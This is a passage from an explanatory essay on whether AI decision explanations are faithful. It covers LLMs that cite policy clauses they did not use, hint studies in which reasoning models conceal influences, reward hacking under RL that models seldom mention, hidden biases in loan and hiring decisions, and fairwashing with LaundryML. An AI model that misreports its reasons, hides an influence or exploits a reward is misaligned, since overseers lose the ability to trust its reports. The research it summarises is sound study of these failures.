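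The team then moved the decision into fixed rules. These produce a record of the decision, the rules that fired, the inputs they used, any uncertainty and the points that justify the result. The language model may only reword this record. A separate check rejects an explanation if it changes the decision, leaves out a stated uncertainty or adds a reason that the record doesn't contain. One rejected explanation gave "sufficient historical behavior trends" as the reason for approving a case. It was in the right format, but the record contained no such trends.

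Writing the rules down also exposed a mistake in their order. A rule about high risk ran before one that was supposed to force a denial, so some cases bypassed the denial. Each rule had passed its own tests, but rerunning whole cases revealed the fault, and the team fixed it by setting an explicit order.

This explains the step from record to wording about as well as an explanation can. But one of the two inputs in the article's sample record is "risk_score", and the article doesn't explain where that score comes from. If a person calculates it with a published formula, a reader can trace the record back to the facts of the case. If a learned model produces it, the high-risk rule is a threshold rule like the lender's cutoff of 620. The system could then reach the same decision every time and word it with perfect accuracy, but the person refused still wouldn't learn why the score was high.

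## Language models that cite a rule as their reason

In the medical and invoice systems, fixed code applied the rules, so an auditor could rely on at least that step. Many systems have no such code and instead give a language model a written policy and a case. The model returns a decision and cites a clause as its reason. For example, a moderation model might remove a post and give the reason as "Rule 4, harassment". A single learned component interpreted the rule, assessed the post, made the decision and wrote the reason, although the output looks like an entry in a rule engine's log.

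### How models learn to cite a policy

One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a policy and some content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). An ordinary moderation classifier is not given the policy. It learns from thousands of labelled examples, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum can write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and start using it without retraining the model.

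The approach comes from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments about which content broke a policy, and reports that this taught it to reason about how the policy leads to a judgment. But because the reward depended on the judgment, a model that reached the expert's answer because a post resembled earlier bad posts would get the same reward as one that worked through the policy's clauses.

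An earlier method trains chatbots to recall a policy that isn't in the prompt. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used it on its o-series models, starting with a model trained without any safety data:

1. Engineers put the relevant safety rules in the prompt and have a model write out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which can see the rules, filters the results.
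2. They delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining text. It learns what the rules contain and how to write reasoning that refers to them.
3. They train it further by reinforcement learning. As BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains, a judge model scores the responses against the rules.

In OpenAI's published sample, a user sends a coded request for an untraceable way to pay for an adult website. The model decodes it, writes "Let's check the policy", decides that the user wants help breaking the law, and refuses.

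The model cites rules because the training examples in the second step are full of citations. The method also encourages the model to use the rules, since answers that follow them score better. But none of the three steps checks whether a particular answer would have been different without the clause it cites.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. OpenAI did not directly optimise this reasoning during training. The report also tests the models on several policies at once and counts a case as correct only if the model gets every policy right. The larger model was correct in 46.3 per cent of cases, compared with 32.5 per cent for the model it was built from, and it can give a fluent reason even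 when its answer is wrong.

### Changing the rule and keeping the facts

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer. Information can pass through the written reasoning, or it can go straight to the answer. The reasoning can cite a rule in either case. Even if the rule appears before the answer, that doesn't show the model used it, because a model can already be leaning toward an answer before it starts to write.

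One way to test whether a model uses the rule it cites is to change the rule and keep everything else the same. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) did this on legal cases with seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A model might be asked whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, which forbids torture. The answer should probably change even though the facts are the same.

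When prompted to name the legal authority they relied on, the models named the right one in 66.7 to 100 per cent of cases. But when the researchers swapped the article or area of law in European human rights and US Supreme Court cases, only 30.0 to 76.7 per cent of verdicts changed, depending on the model and the test. For clauses in confidentiality agreements, the range was 43.3 to 50.0 per cent.

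These figures overstate the problem, because two articles can lead to the same correct verdict. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the correct verdicts differ. There were only 12 among the 30 contract cases, and in those the models changed their verdicts 50.0 to 66.7 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, a model gave the same verdict for two clauses that required different ones. It may have ignored the clause, or tried to apply it and got it wrong.

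Some verdicts also changed for reasons unrelated to the law. In one set of human rights cases, rewording the question without altering its meaning changed 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of verdicts. In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced only the name of a precedent in a passage with "Doe v. Roe", and at most 21.7 per cent of answers changed. The name may have been unnecessary, since the surrounding text could already contain enough to find the answer.

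Rewording a policy can also change which rule a model claims to apply. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an AI agent that republished material from a public health website. A DeepSeek model judged this safe three times in a row. When the researchers reworded the safety policy without changing its meaning, the model judged the same conduct unsafe, citing the rule on private or confidential information. The material was public, so that rule hardly fits. The policy also contained the rule under both wordings, so its presence can't explain the change in verdict.

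In a more realistic test, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave current models 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky. They also gave the models Bluesky's moderation policy, which they divided into 177 rules, or shorter versions of it. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to those of human reviewers, so the written rules affected some outcomes. But 95 to 96 per cent of decisions stayed the same however much of the policy the model had. Most of those posts were probably easy cases, such as graphic photographs, which a model can recognise without a rule.

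Majumdar and colleagues had language models judge a set of posts that Bluesky had already moderated, then asked them to quote the rules behind each decision. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, each left about half of the policy uncited. When the two models reached the same decision, they tended to cite the same rules. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma more often quoted the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often quoted the exceptions.

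We would expect this pattern if the rules had guided the decisions, but also if each model had made its decision first and then found a rule to match. To tell these apart, a platform could delete the cited rule and run the case again. This is possible because the policy is in the prompt. It is much harder with deliberative alignment, where the model has learned the policy in training.

Giving models better definitions may mainly improve how they word their reasons. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested models on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed and use with pride or affection. The models had to decide whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, with and without definitions of those two terms.

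When the prompt included the definitions, every important word from them appeared prominently in the models' explanations. The words appeared in explanations for both labels. "Reclamatory", which had not been prominent without the definitions, became one of the most distinctive words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. The labels improved for some models but got worse for others, including Llama 3 and a model called WildChat, which made more wrong changes than right ones. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. These were older models, though, and newer ones might make better use of a definition.

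### Planting an influence

Changing a cited rule tests a reason that the model gave. To look for reasons that it left out, researchers plant one. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers option C. If the answer moves to C, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint:

reporting rate = (answers that moved to the hint and acknowledge it) / (all answers that moved to the hint)

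The method goes back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They found that suggested answers and other biasing features changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), later researchers found models that said a question contained no hints while using one.

In 2025, Anthropic's paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

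Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 exam questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't clearly better. Models acknowledged leaked answer keys 79.4 per cent of the time, but acknowledged hints claiming that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5 per cent of the time.

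Absolute rates like these depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge counted more kinds of acknowledgment, and the model may have been updated between the tests. Scoring the same answers with a different procedure raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. Some answers may also match the hint by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by asking open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer, and by using only questions that the model gets right without the hint.

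A model's reasoning can mention an influence that its final answer leaves out. Young searched for words connected with each hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the model on which OpenAI built the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. A keyword search is crude, and the further training that produced gpt-oss-safeguard may have changed this behaviour. Still, a company that stores only final answers may be discarding the more informative record.

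Most of these hints are blunt remarks in the question itself. In a real decision, an irrelevant fact is more likely to be somewhere in a file. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on 15 open-weight models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for views on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's politics or other preferences. Sometimes a summary stated the preference, and sometimes the model had to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. The evidence came either in the user's message or through a software tool, as if the model had looked it up.

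The reasoning counted only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not if it only mentioned the preference. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came through a tool rather than the user's message. The drop from message to tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models.

Gema and colleagues also calculate how often a model adopts a preference without recording the decision:

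unrecorded influence = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If a model follows the preference in half of its answers and records this in 60 per cent of those, it follows the preference without recording it in 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent, of all answers. The figure falls if the model records the preference more often or follows it less often.

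Instructing the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools on only seven of the 15 models. With Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded influence rose for users' messages, not because it fell for tools. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning barely changed the gap.

### Loans, jobs and university places

Experiments on loan and hiring decisions are closer to the systems people would want explained. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen real CVs whose names indicated different races and genders. Every prompt contained an instruction against bias, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed account of fair hiring.

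In simple tests, the models followed this policy and showed almost no bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, in favour of black and female candidates. The models consistently gave neutral-sounding justifications in their written reasoning. Removing names didn't solve the problem, because a college affiliation that suggested the candidate's race could also bias the models.

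Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for such influences automatically. A language model looked at 30 cases from each task and proposed attributes that might matter. It then wrote two versions of each case that differed in one attribute. Seven models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students, and explained their decisions. The researchers reported an attribute if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. Reasoning that dismissed an attribute as irrelevant counted as citing it.

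| Decision | Change to the application | Model | Rise in acceptance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | minority instead of majority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Loan | more proficient English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Loan | more formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Job interview | female instead of male | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 |
| Job interview | Spanish language ability | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
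| University place | female instead of male | QwQ-32B | 6.0 |
| University place | name that doesn't sound white | Gemma 3 12B | 5.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications with identical finances that differed in a single sentence about religion. It rejected one, treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, finding that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the change of religion produced about 92 more approvals. The reasoning cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped.

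Someone who read only the rejection would find nothing wrong with it. The debt ratio was real, and a lending policy could well make it a ground for refusal. As with Rotterdam's penalties, a reader can see the problem only by comparing the decision with a case that was treated differently. A written policy may even make the problem harder to notice, because its list of permitted grounds gives the model acceptable reasons for either decision.

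The 12.4 per cent figure needs care because a trivial change in wording can flip a borderline application, and leaving religion out of the reasoning is then correct. The evidence for an effect of religion is that more decisions flipped in one direction than in the other, so no single pair proves it. The exact sizes of the effects are also uncertain. For about a third of the biases the study found, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the shift included zero. The loan and university applications were synthetic, and an edit meant to change one attribute may have changed others. All seven models have newer successors.

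The search worked fairly well when the researchers knew which biases were present. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain attributes, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. Their method detected 85 per cent of the secret biases and never classified an open one as secret.

Moderation systems could have the same weakness. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example prompt that includes the account's name and biography along with the post. If the rule concerns only what a post contains, the name shouldn't affect the decision, but it is still part of the model's input. A platform could test for an effect by swapping the names on a few thousand posts and comparing the decisions.

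### When stated reasoning is more informative

A model's written reasoning is better evidence when the model needs it to reach the answer. For example, if the leave policy requires 12 months' service and an employee's service is split into three periods that all count, the model may have to write down each period and add them up. If an auditor changes one of those figures and the answer changes accordingly, the answer depends on the written sum. By contrast, a model may not need any written steps to decide whether a post is rude. Young cites a 2023 study in which Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

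Arcuschin and colleagues accept that a complex task can make the reasoning necessary, but point out that it can still be incomplete. In the leave example, the model might add up the months correctly but interpret an unclear start date more generously for one employee than for another. The sum would have contributed to the decision, but the reader still wouldn't learn why one employee qualified.

Reasoning models also seem to report a hint's influence more often than ordinary language models do. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. This advantage may not carry over to decisions about people. When Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a non-reasoning counterpart on loan applications, the two models cited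 almost the same share of the proposed attributes and had the same number of biases that they did not mention.

Further training can improve or worsen how accurately a model reports its reasons. *CRoS* describes a training method that rewards a causal link between reasoning and answer, and reports gains in accuracy and faithfulness. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 experiments, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints that earned a reward, but the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. A developer who rewards only correct decisions therefore has no reason to expect accurate explanations.

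Writing out its reasons may also make a model's decisions fairer, even if the reasons are incomplete. Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller hiring biases than Karvonen and Marks had found with the same CVs, and note that this fits the earlier finding that written reasoning reduces bias.

Models differ in how openly they discuss sensitive attributes. For one attribute related to race, GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6 per cent of its ordinary responses and Grok 4.1 Fast in 67.5 per cent. But a mention can also be inaccurate. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Checking that claim requires changing the background and seeing whether the decision stays the same.

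## Rule lists built to make an unfair model look fair

Misleading rules can be accidental, as when a language model cites a rule it didn't use, but an organisation can also publish them on purpose. Suppose a lender's model approves men more often than women, and the refused women demand an explanation. The lender could fit many readable rule lists to the model's decisions, then publish one that treats men and women alike. Presenting an unfair model through an explanation that makes it look fair is called fairwashing. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) describe LaundryML, a program they wrote to show that this can be done systematically.

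### How LaundryML works

The procedure has four steps:

1. The company runs its black box on the people who have complained and records each decision. LaundryML needs only these decisions, not the model's inner workings.
2. A modified version of CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's three-rule list, finds the rule list that best combines agreement with the black box and equal treatment of the two groups.
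3. The program bans one of the conditions in that list and searches again, which produces a different list. It repeats this until it has, for example, 50 lists.
4. The company publishes a list that is much fairer than the black box but still agrees with it most of the time.

Each search minimises

(1 − β) × (share of cases where the list and the black box disagree) + β × (unfairness) + λ × (number of rules)

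Unfairness is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. When β is 0, the search produces an ordinary surrogate model. When β is 0.5, it accepts one more percentage point of disagreement if this narrows the gap between the groups by more than one point.

### What it produced

Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on census records, used to predict who earns more than $50,000, and on ProPublica's data about reoffending in Florida. The black box was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, both times. They chose the list with the highest fidelity among those that were at most half as unfair as the black box.

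| | Census income, by gender | Reoffending, by race |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups, black box | 13 points | 17 points |
| Gap between groups, chosen list | 5.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Fidelity of chosen list | 90.8% | 74.8% |

A tool that ranks inputs by their influence on a model's output placed gender second in the black box trained on census data and last in the rule list. For the reoffending data, race ranked fifth in the black box and 13th in the list.

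The census list hides the unfair model more convincingly, because 90.8 per cent fidelity seems high. The reoffending list gives a different prediction from the black box for about a quarter of the people, so anyone who asked for its fidelity would have reason to doubt the list.

Another version of LaundryML explains a single decision about one person. It builds rule lists from the cases most similar to that person's, and the chosen list must give the person the same outcome as the black box. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on 2,634 women and 285 black defendants who had received unfavourable predictions. With β at 0.9, they found a list with no gender gap for each woman. For each defendant, they found a list at most half as unfair as the black box.

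These results look stronger than those for the whole model, but the standard is much easier to meet, because fidelity here means matching the model's decision for just one person. A one-line list that refused everyone would match the model's decision to refuse a woman and treat men and women identically, so it would score perfectly on both fidelity and fairness.

### One of the published lists

*Fairwashing* prints the list chosen for the reoffending model. It applies the first line that fits:

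1. If the person has 16 to 27 prior offences, predict reoffending.
2. If the person has 9 to 14 prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. If the person is over 45, predict no reoffending.
4. If the person has a juvenile offence in the "other" category, predict reoffending.
5. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

A reader would conclude that the model bases its predictions on people's age and criminal record. The list hides the influence of race on the black box and more than half of the gap between the racial groups. It also doesn't show that the black box made a different prediction from the list for one person in four.

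As printed, the list skips people with exactly 15 prior offences and people with more than 27. It would predict "no reoffending" for someone aged 40 with 30 prior offences and no juvenile record. Nobody would write such a policy by hand, but this doesn't show an intent to deceive, since searches run without that intent also produce odd rules, such as Wang's rule about appeals launched in June.

### Why there are so many lists to choose from

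LaundryML works because many different rule lists can imitate a model about equally well. In *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) found about 23,000 lists of at most three lines that predicted reoffending on the COMPAS data with accuracy within 15 percentage points of the best list's. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set.

Fifteen points is a wide margin, but predictions varied even among the lists within one point of the best. One of these lists gave 11 per cent of people a different prediction from the best list, and 29 per cent of people would have got a different prediction under at least one of them.

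Mata and colleagues print two competing lists from the wider collection. The first predicts reoffending for people with a juvenile felony who now face a felony charge, and for people with more than three prior offences but no juvenile misdemeanours. The second predicts it for men with any juvenile crimes and for people aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences. The first list is right 62.5 per cent of the time and the second 60.9 per cent, yet they disagree about 32.5 per cent of people.

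These lists predict what people went on to do, whereas LaundryML's lists predict a black box's decisions. But both come from the same kind of search, so a company can expect a similarly wide choice of lists. It can then pick one whose predictions differ from the model's decisions for the people the model treats unfairly.

Suppose a lender's model decides loan applications from 500 men and 500 women, and two rule lists each match its decisions for 900 of the 1,000 applicants.

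| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 300 | 200 | 20 points |
| List with evenly spread errors | 290 | 210 | 16 points |
| List with errors only on refused women | 300 | 300 | none |

The list with evenly spread errors reverses a tenth of the model's approvals and a tenth of its refusals among both men and women. The other list matches the model for every man and for every woman the model approved, but it approves 100 women whom the model refused. Both lists have 90 per cent fidelity. Because the list is only a surrogate, the model still makes the decisions, and none of the 100 women gets a loan.

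One of these women could check herself against the published list and find that she qualifies. The lender could reply that every simplification has exceptions. She would need to know about the other 99 women to see the pattern.

The largest gap that a list can hide depends on its fidelity F and the smaller group's share p of all cases:

largest hidden gap = (1 − F) / p

In the example this is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20 points, which is the whole gap. If women made up a fifth of the applicants, a list with 96 per cent fidelity could hide the same gap. Unfair treatment of a group is therefore easier to hide when the group is a small minority.

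### New people and new models

A list fitted to one group of complainants might fail when applied to other people or after the company updates its model. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested both possibilities on four datasets with four types of black box. As explanations, they built rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs.

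The logistic regressions could be less than half as unfair as the black box and still have high fidelity to its outputs. Fidelity was above 96 per cent for predicting responses to bank marketing, 92 per cent for census income, 90 per cent for credit card default and 81 per cent for COMPAS. Making the black box look fairer lowered fidelity only slightly compared with explanations built without any fairness limit.

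These explanations did almost as well on people whose data had not been used to build them. Fidelity dropped considerably for a minority of the explanations, but an auditor testing most of them on a fresh sample would have seen no clear warning sign. A company could therefore use the same explanation to justify later decisions.

Many explanations built for one model also passed as explanations of other models. In one test on the census data, an explanation agreed with the neural network it was built for in 95 per cent of cases, and with three other types of model in 93 to 95 per cent. This is partly because models trained on the same data tend to agree with each other. If a rule list agrees with its original model in 95 per cent of cases, and a second model agrees with the original in 96 per cent, the list must agree with the second model in at least 91 per cent. The explanations did not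 transfer for some combinations of model and fairness limit.

At the same fidelity, the explanations covered a wider range of unfairness on the census data than on COMPAS, so a company could use fairwashing to hide a gap more easily on the census data.

### When the explainer has something to hide

An organisation may not need a program like LaundryML. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish situations where people share a goal from those where their interests conflict. Engineers debugging their own model want the most accurate explanation possible. A bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to prefer one the applicant can't contest.

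According to Bordt and colleagues, the bank has room to do this because it chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model itself and the reference data, such as the comparison groups in credit refusals. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. The bank could truthfully give an applicant whichever explanation was least embarrassing.

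The choice of model can change the explanation even if it hardly changes the decisions. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ for a patient who got the same prediction from both. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) recounts how a dishonest owner can make a biased model look unbiased in SHAP and LIME explanations. The model discriminates on real records but gives harmless outputs on the altered records that those methods use.

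Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the company's explanations and test the model directly. Even a basic check that an explanation matches the model requires the examiner to run cases through the model. An examiner who can do that can also measure how the model treats different groups, using data the company didn't choose.

This is convincing for an examiner who is looking for discrimination. It is less convincing for a refused applicant, who can't run the model but might still learn that the bank had her income wrong if she were given a partial reason. Bordt and colleagues also argue that there is generally no single true reason for a complicated black box's decision. That doesn't apply when a written rule decides a case on its own, as the hypothetical lender's bankruptcy rule does.

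### What fidelity requirements and readable models can prevent

A regulator could limit fairwashing by requiring high fidelity. A minimum of 90 per cent would have ruled out LaundryML's reoffending list but not its census list. At 98 per cent, a list can hide at most 4 percentage points of the gap between two groups of the same size, but up to 20 points if one group makes up a tenth of the cases. Requiring 98 per cent within each group would keep the maximum at 4 points whatever the groups' sizes. But a short rule list may be unable to imitate a complex model that closely, even if the company is honest.

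A rule list with high fidelity to the model can hide only a limited gap in outcomes, but it can still use different facts from the model, as in Rudin's recidivism example. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that this is possible even with perfect fidelity, if a permitted input always has the same value as a forbidden one.

They also tested how such explanations affect trust. They built a bail model that used race and gender, then wrote three rule-based explanations of it with 97.3 to 98.9 per cent fidelity. Law students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

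| Shown to students | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 10% |
| Explanation without any of these | 70% |
| Explanation with relevant criminal history but not race or gender | 88% |

Only 41 students took part, about ten per group, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are very large.

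The model in this experiment was a readable set of rules, and nearly everyone who saw those rules rejected it. This supports Rudin's case for models that are readable throughout. If the published rules make the decisions, the two can't disagree, so no disagreements can be concentrated on a disadvantaged group. A company could still lie about which rules it uses, but a single decision that contradicted the published rules would expose the lie. A single contradiction wouldn't show that a surrogate was misleading, because people expect surrogates to be wrong sometimes.

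A company could also choose readable rules whose conditions look harmless but act as proxies for race. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that tested this in settings where interests conflict.

Having many good models to choose from can also help the people affected. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, reports that under weak assumptions a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. *Falling Trees* (2026) cites recent work showing that these sets contain models that do well on fairness. If a company publishes a fairer rule list and says the list closely matches its black box, a regulator can ask why the company doesn't use the list for its decisions.

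### Misleading without meaning to

An honest surrogate can also make a model look fairer than it is. In the lending example, the list with evenly spread errors showed a gap of 16 points when the real gap was 20. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, show why this happens. If a surrogate makes errors at the same rates in both groups,

gap in the surrogate = gap in the model × (T − F)

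Here T is the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and F is the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate approves. In the example, 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) gives 16. The surrogate's errors shrink the gap between the groups, so a smaller gap in the explanation than in the model isn't proof of deceit.

Ordinary choices can have a larger effect. An analyst might fit several surrogates, find that some mention gender, and choose one that doesn't because it looks simpler or less likely to cause trouble. The analyst has then done by hand roughly what LaundryML does, perhaps without comparing how the surrogates treat men and women. A woman who is refused is equally misled whether or not the analyst meant to deceive her. Intent matters for deciding whom to punish, but an organisation should have to correct the explanation in both cases.

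Even accurate information can make an unfair model look fair. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed the model to 83 people, along with varying amounts of correct but unhelpful detail, such as its accuracy of 93.7 per cent, which was lower than the 94.8 per cent achieved by predicting that everyone would pass. People who saw the most detail agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the others. They also trusted it more than those who saw the least. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing. Ratings of racial fairness rose significantly with more detail, but ratings of gender bias and overall ethics did not.

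The published research on fairwashing does not identify any real deployment that deliberately used a rule list like LaundryML's. The dishonest company in Aïvodji and colleagues' paper is hypothetical, and the experiments used existing datasets. The Dun & Bradstreet case, where the explanation didn't seem to match the real assessment, comes closer, but the CJEU didn't decide whether the agency had meant to mislead anyone. The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that companies don't do this, since outsiders rarely get the decisions they would need to compare with a published explanation.

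## How unfaithful explanations can be detected

The tests someone can use to detect a false explanation depend on what they can see. A group of refused loan applicants may have only their letters, while an auditor may have the lender's logs and a regulator may be able to run the model. More access allows stronger tests, but every test misses something, and a company that expects a particular test can prepare for it.

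### Matched pairs

The simplest test requires only the system's decisions. The tester submits two cases that differ in one attribute and compares the results. Suppose a lender approves a man and refuses a woman whose application is otherwise identical, and gives her "length of employment" as the reason. Length of employment can't be the whole explanation, because the man had worked for just as long.

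A single pair is convincing only if the system always gives the same answer to the same case. Language models often don't, so a tester should first submit the same case several times to see how often the decision changes anyway.

Matched-pair tests also miss bias that enters through proxies. Changing the gender or nationality in someone's record could not have exposed the bias in Amsterdam's welfare model, because the model used neither as an input.

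### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, show why a tester needs at least two answers to detect an unfaithful explanation. They imagine a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives an acceptable reason, such as white shoes. A rejected guest can confirm that his shoes are white, but he can't tell whether the bouncer would turn away everyone in white shoes.

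A company can do the same with any model. It makes the discriminatory decision first, then builds a second model that ignores the forbidden attributes but gives the same decision in this one case, and explains the second model instead. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a model always exists. An extreme version refuses anyone who matches this person on every permitted attribute and accepts everyone else. Less extreme versions are easy to find too, because for any given decision, half of all possible models that ignore the forbidden attributes would give the same one.

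If the original model is a decision tree, the company can produce a misleading explanation just by pruning it. It deletes each question about a forbidden attribute and keeps the branch that the person would have followed. In one example, a club turns away a 62-year-old in disguise, and the pruned tree gives the disguise as the reason, even though a 49-year-old in the same disguise gets in.

Those two guests match on every permitted attribute but got opposite decisions, so the club's claim that it ignores age must be false. Every model whose decisions depend on a forbidden attribute has at least one such pair, but a tester may have to search for a long time to find one.

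Le Merrer and Trédan measured how long with 30 small neural networks trained on German credit data. They took 50 people and gave each of them the forbidden attributes of the other 49 in turn. Exchanging all four attributes (employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status) changed 4.25 per cent of decisions. Exchanging only sex and marital status changed 0.27 per cent. If each test has a probability p of changing the decision, the chance that n independent tests all fail to do so is

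(1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, a tester would need about 107 pairs if they exchanged all four attributes and about 1,700 if they exchanged only sex and marital status. The paper gives 160 and 2,555 for 99 per cent confidence, but those figures correspond to 99.9 per cent.

The numbers are high because these networks made little use of the forbidden attributes. One or two pairs would expose a bouncer who turned away everyone of one skin colour. Weak discrimination takes far longer to find, and a company can slow the search by limiting how many queries each user may send. A few dozen attempts that find no pair revealing discrimination are therefore poor evidence that a system is fair.

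### Comparing people who got the same reason

People who can't submit invented cases can pool the decisions and explanations they have received. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures of faithfulness that they can use. Suppose a program labels a photograph "savannah" and gives the explanation that it contains a zebra. Consistency is the share of photographs with that same explanation that got the label "savannah". Sufficiency is the share of all photographs containing a zebra that got the label, whatever explanation the program gave.

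Consistency is of little use for credit refusals, because lenders give reasons only to people they refuse. Everyone who was told "too many late payments" therefore got the same decision, even if the reason was false. To measure sufficiency, an auditor must also find approved applicants with just as many late payments. The auditor can't do this if the letter gives only "length of residence", because every applicant has one.

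Dasgupta and colleagues compare two rules that explain why a model predicted a low income for one man in census data. The looser rule applied to 7,438 people, and the model predicted a low income for 95 per cent of them. The stricter rule had three conditions and applied to 1,690 people, of whom 98 per cent got that prediction. Stricter rules tend to be more accurate, but they leave the auditor with fewer people to compare.

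To estimate sufficiency for a whole system, the auditor calculates this share for each person's reason, leaving that person out, and averages the results. A reason that applies to nobody else counts as zero, so the estimate can be far too low in a small sample. In one test, a decision tree with 2,048 endpoints served as both the model and its explanation. The true value was therefore 1, but the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 cases. If every explanation is unique, no sample is large enough, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a perfect explainer can then look identical to one whose true sufficiency is 0.5.

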